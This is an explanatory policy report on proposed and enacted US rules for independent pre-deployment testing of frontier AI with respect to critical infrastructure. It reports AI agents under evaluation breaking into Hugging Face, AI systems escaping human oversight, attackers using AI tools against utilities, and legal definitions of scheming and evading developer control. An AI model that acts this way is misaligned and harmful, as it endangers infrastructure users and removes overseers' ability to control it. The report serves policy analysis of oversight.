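# Mandatory independent testing of AI before it is used on critical infrastructure

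## What is independent testing before deployment, and why is it proposed for critical infrastructure?

Independent testing before deployment means that a body other than the developer, the company that trained an AI system, examines the system before it goes into use. So far this has been mostly voluntary, with developers testing their own models and inviting outsiders in when they choose. In 2025 and 2026, American legislators proposed requiring it for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. One of their reasons is that such a model could help someone cut off water, power, hospital care or payments, or could fail while helping to run these services.

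A testing rule can be compulsory, require a tester independent of the developer, require the test before deployment, and apply specifically to infrastructure, but few rules do all four. The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, for example, provides for government access to new models before wider release only if the developer agrees. "Deployment" can mean the release of a model to customers or the public or, more strictly, the moment when a particular utility or hospital switches a system on.

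### What counts as critical infrastructure

Congress wrote the usual American definition of critical infrastructure in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that losing them would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The definition is still law, and later statutes often use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Presidential directives, rather than the definition itself, list the 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear power, transport, and water. A federal agency is responsible for each sector (the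 Environmental Protection Agency for water, the Treasury for finance), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates them all.

A definition this broad is hard to apply. When the Department of Homeland Security tried to list the country's critical assets, its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier. A law that required testing of any AI "used in critical infrastructure", without narrowing the term, could cover AI in a hospital's billing software as well as AI that controls a dam's gates.

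Private companies own much of this infrastructure, and they do not bear all the losses when it fails. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan in January 2019, on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas network from collapsing, and carmakers stopped production. The utility's own investigation found that it had maintained the equipment properly, but that high winds had made a routine venting procedure dangerous. No AI was involved, but the case illustrates why governments sometimes do not leave safety to the owner's judgement. Still, the federal government relies largely on voluntary cooperation with the 16 sectors. Most developed countries add compulsory rules in some sectors, usually where a failure could be catastrophic, as with nuclear plants, gas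 pipelines and airliners.

### Two routes by which AI affects infrastructure

AI can affect a water plant from the inside if the operator (the utility or other body that runs the infrastructure) installs it. It can also affect the plant from the outside if someone uses it to attack the plant, or if an AI agent (software that takes actions by itself) accesses the plant's systems without being instructed to. The inside and outside risks call for different tests.

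Operators have used simple forms of machine learning for years. Small predictive models run on some of the local controllers that regulate pumps and other equipment, and larger ones use sensor records to forecast when a machine will need repair. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used in business offices. Nine government agencies described this layering in December 2025 in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance led by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre. The guidance also lists how these systems can fail. A model loses accuracy when the plant changes its process and the new data no longer resemble the training data. False alarms wear operators out, and staff who rely on the system forget how to run the equipment by hand. A language model can produce a plausible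 but false answer, and the agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant.

Testing for this inside route covers the whole installation: the model, the controllers it touches, the network between them and the people on shift. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to start on dedicated test equipment, then use realistic systems that include actual hardware but serve no customers, and only then try the AI in live operation. Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control at every point. The operator has most of the responsibility because nobody else knows the plant, though the agencies want suppliers to disclose where they have embedded AI and to let the operator turn it off. In separate 2026 guidance on AI agents, CISA and its partners advised organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access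 to critical systems. Both sets of guidance are advisory. The December 2025 guidance specifically addresses infrastructure and calls for testing before deployment, but it leaves that testing to operators and their suppliers.

AI can threaten a utility from outside even if the utility owns none. An attacker may use a model against it, or an AI agent may act against it unprompted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For this kind of threat, testers check whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, and whether its safeguards hold when a user asks it to do so. No water utility could run such a test on every model in the world, so the duty has to fall on the developer, and the test has to come before release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it,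 the developer cannot take them back.

Outsiders can also test an operator's defences without examining any AI model. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that CISA ran voluntary tests of this kind at two infrastructure organisations that had asked for them. At one, the agency's mock attackers took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security staff noticing, while staff at the other caught and isolated the first intrusion.

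A good result on one route is little evidence of safety on the other. A model with no hacking ability could still misread a sensor and recommend a dangerous dose of chlorine, and a model that never made that mistake might be very good at breaking into computer systems.

### Kinds of review

People in this field use "evaluation", "audit" and "verification" loosely, and often use "third-party assessment" to mean all three. To see how they differ, suppose a town's water utility wants a model that recommends chlorine doses.

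An evaluation runs the system to measure what it does. The tester feeds it a year of recorded sensor readings, some deliberately falsified, and counts the dangerous recommendations. An audit checks conduct against a stated rule and does not have to involve running the model. The auditor reads the logs to see whether a member of staff approved each change of dose, as the utility's written procedure requires. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. If the supplier promises that control returns to staff within ten seconds of a sensor failure, the verifier disconnects a sensor and times the handover. Several American proposals use the word more broadly. In them, an independent verification organisation is a private body that government licenses or recognises to judge whether a developer's risk controls are adequate.

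In certification, a recognised body confirms in writing that the dosing product meets a published standard, and other utilities can then rely on the certificate without repeating the work. This requires a suitable standard, and CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that current international AI standards were mostly written for office computing rather than plant control.

Reviews also differ in who conducts them. In a first-party review, the supplier examines its own product. In a second-party review, the customer does, as when the utility tries out the dosing system before signing the contract. A third-party review is conducted by an outside laboratory or another body that is neither the supplier nor the customer. A supplier can audit itself, so an audit is not necessarily independent. The nine agencies' guidance lets an operator either conduct regular security audits or obtain proof that the supplier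 has conducted them.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives two reasons for preferring outsiders: they could reduce conflicts of interest, and they bring a wider range of expertise than a company's own staff. They may not reduce conflicts of interest, however, if a third-party laboratory depends on the supplier for its next contract, because it then has much the same reason as the supplier to hope for a good result.

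### The six steps of a testing regime

Any compulsory testing scheme, whether for a chlorine-dosing tool or a frontier model, has to settle six questions in turn, each with its own dispute.

1. Something must trigger the duty: a first release, a later change to the model, or an operator's plan to switch a system on. The argument is over where to draw the line. Several laws and bills count a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold can catch a huge model that never goes near a pump and miss a small one that controls it.

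2. Someone must choose the tester. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to do the work, because in his view private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace it, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported in November 2026. If the testers are private, the dispute moves to whether the developer may pick and pay them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had told her they watch their words because they want companies "to let us back in".

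3. The tester needs access. A developer can offer the same interface that customers get, or it can open up much more. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in 2026 that urged companies to give outside testers the same access as their own safety employees.

4. The tester runs the test, and critics ask what the result means. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology, it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend, and hard to foresee how people will use a general-purpose system. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks, for example, and a treatment plant with thirty-year-old controllers is a different place.

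5. The tester writes a report, and somebody decides who may read it. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. A full account of how a model broke into a pumping station would also be useful to people who want to break into one.

6. Somebody makes a decision. If a bad report cannot delay a release, the regime amounts to a duty to disclose. If it can, the questions are who may say no, how quickly, and with what appeal. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were debating whether the government should have to go through the federal courts to block a model, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described.

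### Why lawmakers took this up in 2026

The infrastructure argument gained force from a series of attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026, which members of Congress were citing by September. Reports differ on how many states were affected. ABC News' *2 New Jersey municipal water systems targeted in cyberattacks* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said at least a dozen, while the FBI counted at least 30 attempts in seven states, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Two NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks that briefly cut computer controls* (2026). The attackers targeted small, internet-accessible computers that operate pumps and valves, and in some cases changed their addresses and passwords. Two New Jersey utilities temporarily lost the ability to monitor their equipment remotely, but staff switched to manual operation and kept the water flowing. In Georgia, the Clayton County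 Water Authority briefly told customers to boil their water. Nobody appears to have fallen ill. Suspicion fell on Iran, although the US government had not formally blamed anyone when those reports appeared.

By August 20 the attacks had led to calls for minimum security standards and more money for utilities, according to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026). The connection with AI came largely from Gottheimer, who argued in CBS News' *Hackers targeting water systems in N.J. and across the U.S* that AI makes it easier to attack small towns. On September 21 he introduced a bill to give infrastructure operators free use of frontier models for defence. "AI didn't create this threat, but it's accelerated it," he said when he announced it (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). But none of these news accounts describes the attackers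 using AI. They got in through vulnerable software on controllers that anyone could reach online. No test of an AI model would have found that vulnerability, so the attacks are much stronger evidence for inspecting utilities than for inspecting models.

Other advocates cited the models' own behaviour. On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders about incidents that summer in which AI systems escaped human oversight. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition argued that auditing must be mandatory and independent because companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wanted developers to work with government experts to "verify and test models". Reuters reported that week that President Trump considered existing powers adequate.

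Firmer evidence that attackers were using AI came in November, after most of these proposals were public. According to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned on November 3 that Britain would likely face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. On November 24, his agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers had taken over automated tools that security teams use to probe their own networks. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the tools took minutes to find weaknesses, such as guessable passwords, that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Some victims suffered break-ins or lost services.

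American agencies reported much the same. On November 13 the FBI issued an alert about one such tool, Artex, which attackers had used against energy, health care and other organisations; some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). On November 30 CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents, some at infrastructure organisations, but gave no number, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. On December 5 the FBI warned of intrusions in which AI did much of the work with little human involvement. It had observed these campaigns since at least October, and their targets included critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers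 automate attacks on US targets*.

These warnings make the outside route hard to dismiss, but the proposals only partly address them. CISA and the British agency both found attackers using familiar techniques at greater speed and scale, so a test would have to measure how quickly, cheaply and persistently a model can carry out known kinds of attack, as well as whether it can devise new ones. According to the British statement quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, some attackers were running cheap open models and others were buying access from illegal resellers. Testing before release can influence what the next model makes possible, but it cannot recall open models that attackers have already downloaded.

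## What have members of Congress proposed?

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make developers submit to outside testing, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. Most of the proposals focus on frontier models and what an attacker could do with one, and contain very little about AI that a utility or hospital installs for its own use. The clearest exception, a 2023 Senate bill, would have let the organisations that used the AI certify it themselves.

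### The 2023 bill on "critical-impact" AI

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who is now the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312, in November 2023. The bill set duties for "critical-impact AI," which meant systems used to make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect in any of three areas, in a way that posed a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. The areas were the direct management and operation of critical infrastructure, criminal justice, and the collection of biometric data without consent. The bill used the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure.

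The phrase "direct management and operation" narrowed the bill's scope considerably. The bill would probably have covered a model that sets a town's chlorine doses, but not the billing software in the same building. It also put the duty on whoever deployed the system, so a water utility could have been responsible even for a model it bought from someone else.

One Senate bill would have required an organisation to assess the risks of its AI system before making it publicly available. The Commerce Department would have written testing standards, and the organisation would have certified to the department that its system met them, much as American carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards. The government could have penalised an organisation that broke the rules, but the bill did not require anyone outside the organisation to examine the system before it went into use.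 The bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 but never reached a vote of the full Senate, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, began revising the bill in 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that the version under discussion in September would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test the company's products. It was not clear what would count as reasonable. Replacing self-certification with a possible government test is a large gain in independence. But the duty had moved from the organisation running the AI to the company that built it, and neither account mentions AI inside a plant.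 A power to send auditors is also weaker than a rule that every model must be tested, because the secretary could decide never to use it.

### Testing by the Energy Department

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a compulsory federal testing programme in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). The bill would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would put the programme in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have long experience with nuclear weapons and very large computers.

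The programme would examine a system's training data and weights. Testers would also attack the model to look for vulnerabilities (red-teaming), and the department would arrange third-party evaluations, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Developers would have to take part and give the department the material it requested. They could not deploy a model until they had done so, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if they deployed it anyway.

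The bill bars developers that refuse to take part from deploying their models, but it sets no score that a model has to reach, so a bad result would not stop a release. The programme could become the "approval" process mentioned in Nextgov's headline, but it would not start as one. The Energy secretary would use the results to design a permanent evaluation framework, and Congress could then decide whether to make a pass compulsory.

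The bill treats infrastructure as something a model might endanger, and has no separate rule for a system that a hospital or power company wants to install. The department would collect data on "adverse AI incidents", which, according to FedScoop, include threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, and scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it.

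Hawley and Blumenthal believed that members of both parties wanted controls on the most dangerous AI, even though the White House warned that heavy regulation would slow American companies in competing with China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not specifically endorse their bill but argued that developers of powerful models should face some accountability before deployment. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, he urged Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk before release. Under such a rule, developers would still do the testing themselves.

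### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it grew out of a 269-page draft on AI policy that the two released in June. The bill would require outside review of the larger developers but would not require any model to pass a test before release.

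The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by computing power and money, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tier below.

- A frontier developer is any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. It must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model no later than the day it deploys it.
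- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has done so.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period. It must retain an independent verification organisation, or IVO, which needs a federal licence.

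The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own rules, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's risk management in practice are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with greater expected benefits may carry more catastrophic risk.

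The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have helped someone build or release a weapon (including a cyber weapon), carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

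The definition does not name critical infrastructure, so coverage depends on how the harm comes about. An AI agent that shut down a regional grid and left more than 50 people dead would clearly count. If nobody died, it might be unclear whether business lost in the blackout counted as property damage. A dosing model that misread a sensor and poisoned a town would probably fall outside the definition, however many people it harmed, because an error is neither an attack nor an escape from control. The summer's attacks on water systems were much too small to qualify.

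Most reviews would follow a regular schedule. An IVO would report at least every six months, more often if it thought the risks called for it, and within seven days if new information overturned one of its earlier findings. The new under secretary of commerce for AI security could also order an extra assessment, for instance after a serious incident or a substantial modification. These reviews could catch a dangerous model fairly soon after release, but a developer could release a new model without waiting for outside review or approval. It would need to have registered with the government and to publish its own report. The report would have to describe how far the developer used outside testers, but the developer would not be required to use any.

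The first of these assessments also might not happen for a long time. The under secretary would have up to 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. A very large developer would then have up to a year after a licensed IVO first had room for a client. Those two periods add up to about eighteen months, and if no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

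Suppose an IVO reports on March 1 that a very large developer's model can take over the controllers at a pumping station, and that the developer's safeguards are too weak. By March 15 the developer must describe how it will respond. The IVO then has a week to give its opinion of the plan, and by March 31 the developer must send the government a summary and publish a redacted report. Customers can keep using the model throughout. The bill sets no penalty for leaving the weakness in place, but it directs the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

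The government could stop a model only if the danger were imminent. An IVO that concluded it was would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and could take effect before the developer had a hearing if there was no time for one. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The orders would apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to need an IVO. They would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to halt a model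 on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and has promoted it around the country, welcomed the bill but asked for powers that the government could use before a catastrophe is imminent. The March example supports that request. IVOs are meant to find inadequate safeguards, but under the bill as introduced, finding one would mostly lead to an exchange of letters.

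A developer that skipped its audit or refused an IVO access could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under these tiers, a company that trained a frontier model for less than $1 billion would not need an audit or an assessment, even if it published the model's weights. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power and money, but nothing in the bill allows anyone to lower them. As training becomes more efficient, models with the same hacking ability could take less computing power to train, and the bill would no longer cover them.

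LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, and shows that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the bill could be part of a package ready for a House vote in December. After the November elections, the two lead sponsors began to diverge. On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to a notice carried by Targeted News Service.

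The updated version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the July text displaced state audit rules for developers more broadly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. None of the changes listed in the roundup would require a developer to pass a test before release, and none concerns infrastructure in particular.

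### Review by the National Security Agency

Josh Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would require developers of the models it covers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that specialises in codes and computer networks, access to each model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also give the NSA information about training, their own safety tests and their deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, MeriTalk reported.

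The agency would have 30 days to complete its review, with a possible extension of another 30. The developer could generally deploy only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also makes the strength of the law depend on how many people the NSA assigned to the work. Every substantial modification would start a new review, so a short-staffed office could miss deadlines and allow models to be deployed before their reviews were finished, perhaps starting with the most complicated ones, which take longest to examine.

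Gottheimer's bill would require a period of government access similar to the one in President Trump's June order, which allows up to 30 days under a voluntary scheme. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee.

The NSA would not depend on the developer for contracts. Its skills also suit the cyber part of the testing, which is most relevant to attacks on utilities. It would learn much less about whether a model gives sound advice in a treatment plant, and the bill does not require it to assess this.

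A review tied to release would also not have covered the summer's best-known incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not released the model behind it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs assess the risks of models that a company uses only internally, at least for the very largest developers, but an assessment every six months might still have come too late to help.

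### Lieu, Cantwell and Sanders

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill". He has not published any text, so it is still unclear who would do the testing and when. He wants federal rules to set a minimum that states may exceed. His existing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would require developers of the most expensive and highest-earning systems to keep a means of shutting them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for ignoring an emergency order. The bill does not require testing, and it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, so it apparently would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

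Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who leads the Democratic minority on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for AI legislation on October 7, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under these principles, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set safety standards for AI capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test systems continuously, and independent auditors would verify that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a model.

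Cantwell's framework is stricter on paper than the FRONTIER Act because it requires an audit before release. It also names risks that matter to infrastructure, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and agents that escape from secure testing environments, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell mentions critical infrastructure directly only as something for defensive AI tools to protect. The framework has no penalties or bill number, and much would depend on the drafting. For example, an audit "before release" could mean a new examination of each model or a recent certificate for the company.

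A bill from Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go furthest. Presented on September 23, it would ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, every advanced system would need federal approval before deployment, with no default in the developer's favour. Of these proposals, it most clearly gives the government the power to keep a model off the market. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which described the bill as unlikely to pass.

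The VET AI Act, from Senators Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, would produce guidelines for outside evaluators to use when a developer wants its claims checked. Capito describes the guidelines as "voluntary" in her office's *Capito, Hickenlooper Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Boost AI Standards, Create Guidelines*. The bill would not require developers to do anything, though a later Congress could base a mandatory scheme on such guidelines.

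### Prospects in the Congress that begins in January 2027

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse that day, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that the 120th Congress convenes the same day and that Democrats will take over the committees. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and hold the Senate 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues.

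The election result favours the people who want compulsory testing. Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee from 2021 to 2025 and could do so again. House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18. Trahan can try to move her version of the FRONTIER Act through a committee that her party controls. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of another proposal in November. Voters also seem interested. In one exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

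Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic side. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, and he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Republican co-sponsors such as Obernolte and Lawler therefore matter more than the size of the Democrats' House majority would suggest, and Trahan's break with Obernolte over state laws would hurt the chances of passing a bill if it lasts.

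Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI because it would take some of their jurisdiction, and rival bills assign the testing to organisations licensed by the Commerce Department, the NSA, the Energy Department or a proposed new department. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring see openings in several areas that interest both parties, but consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain. They think limits on chip exports are the measure that might advance in the weeks before the outgoing Congress ends. Lieu wants his shutdown bill passed in the same period.

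### The proposals compared

None of the proposals in the table has all four features. S. 3312 is the only one firmly tied to infrastructure, but it did not provide for an independent tester. For the FRONTIER Act, the third column refers to an outside test, because the developer itself produces the report it must publish by release day.

| Proposal | Compulsory | Independent of the developer | Before deployment | Tied to infrastructure |
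|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 (2023, lapsed) | Yes | No; the organisation using the AI certified itself | Partly; its own risk assessment came first | Yes |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz's revision (in negotiation) | Yes, if the secretary asks | Yes; government auditors | Undecided | No sign of it so far |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Yes | Yes; Energy Department and third parties | Yes, but the model need not pass | Only as a threat to record |
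| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yes, for larger developers | Yes, though the developer hires the reviewer | No; yearly audits and six-monthly assessments | No |
| American AI Security Act | Yes | Yes; NSA | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | Only through cyber threats |
| Cantwell's framework | Yes | Yes; government and outside experts | Yes | Only through cyber threats |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Yes | Yes; a new federal department | Yes, with approval required | No; covers advanced AI in general |
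| Lieu's testing bill | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet |
| VET AI Act | No | Yes, where a developer takes part | No fixed time | No |

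## What do state laws, European law and voluntary commitments already require?

No American state has enacted a frontier-AI law that requires an outsider to test a model before its release. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, and Massachusetts could adopt a stronger rule before its legislative session ends on January 5, 2027. The European Union's rules for AI in water, gas and electricity supply generally let the AI's provider assess its own product. American officials can examine some models before release, but only under voluntary arrangements with developers.

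### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The state Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its main duties begin on January 1, 2028. From then, "large frontier developers" must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that later passes the revenue threshold has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

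According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks, which is also how DLA Piper (2026) reads it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader audit that covers the developer's obligations under the whole act. On either reading, the auditor spends much of the time comparing the developer's conduct with rules the developer wrote, and does not have to run the model.

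Suppose a framework treats a model as dangerous only if it can take over a regional power grid without human help. A model that could only shut off the pumps in a small town would not count as dangerous, and an auditor could truthfully report that the developer had complied with its framework.

By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, the developer must itself publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently say so and still deploy the model. The audit happens yearly, regardless of release dates, so a model released just after one audit could be in use for most of a year before the next.

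The law could still lead to more outside testing before release, because it makes the promises in a developer's framework enforceable. If a company writes that an outside laboratory will test every new model and then skips a test, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company that promises more therefore takes on more legal risk. It can remove a promise without the state's permission, but it must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and give a reason.

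The Illinois law covers infrastructure only through its definition of catastrophic risk, which is nearly the same as the one in the federal FRONTIER Act and also leaves out ordinary errors inside a plant. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have been reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception had shown materially greater catastrophic risk, and it had happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

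Under the Illinois law, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings, though the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) points out that the law creates no licence or professional board for these auditors. Legislators left eighteen months between the signing and the first audits, which gives an auditing profession some time to develop.

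A federal law could replace the Illinois audit. The state's emergency management agency can recognise federal rules as equivalent, and a developer that meets those rules then satisfies the matching parts of the state law. To qualify, the federal rules must include independent audits, a condition that California and New York do not impose. Congress could also override all three states' laws, as an early draft of the FRONTIER Act might have done, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

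### California and New York: reports from the developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois borrowed most of its law from these two. Both use the same thresholds as Illinois, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. Unlike Illinois, neither state requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this difference as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

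New York legislators passed an audit rule before Illinois did, as part of the RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois passed its own audit rule less than a year after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, with the support of two of the largest developers. That makes it harder to argue that companies could not tolerate an audit, although an audit of a company's own framework is about the mildest kind.

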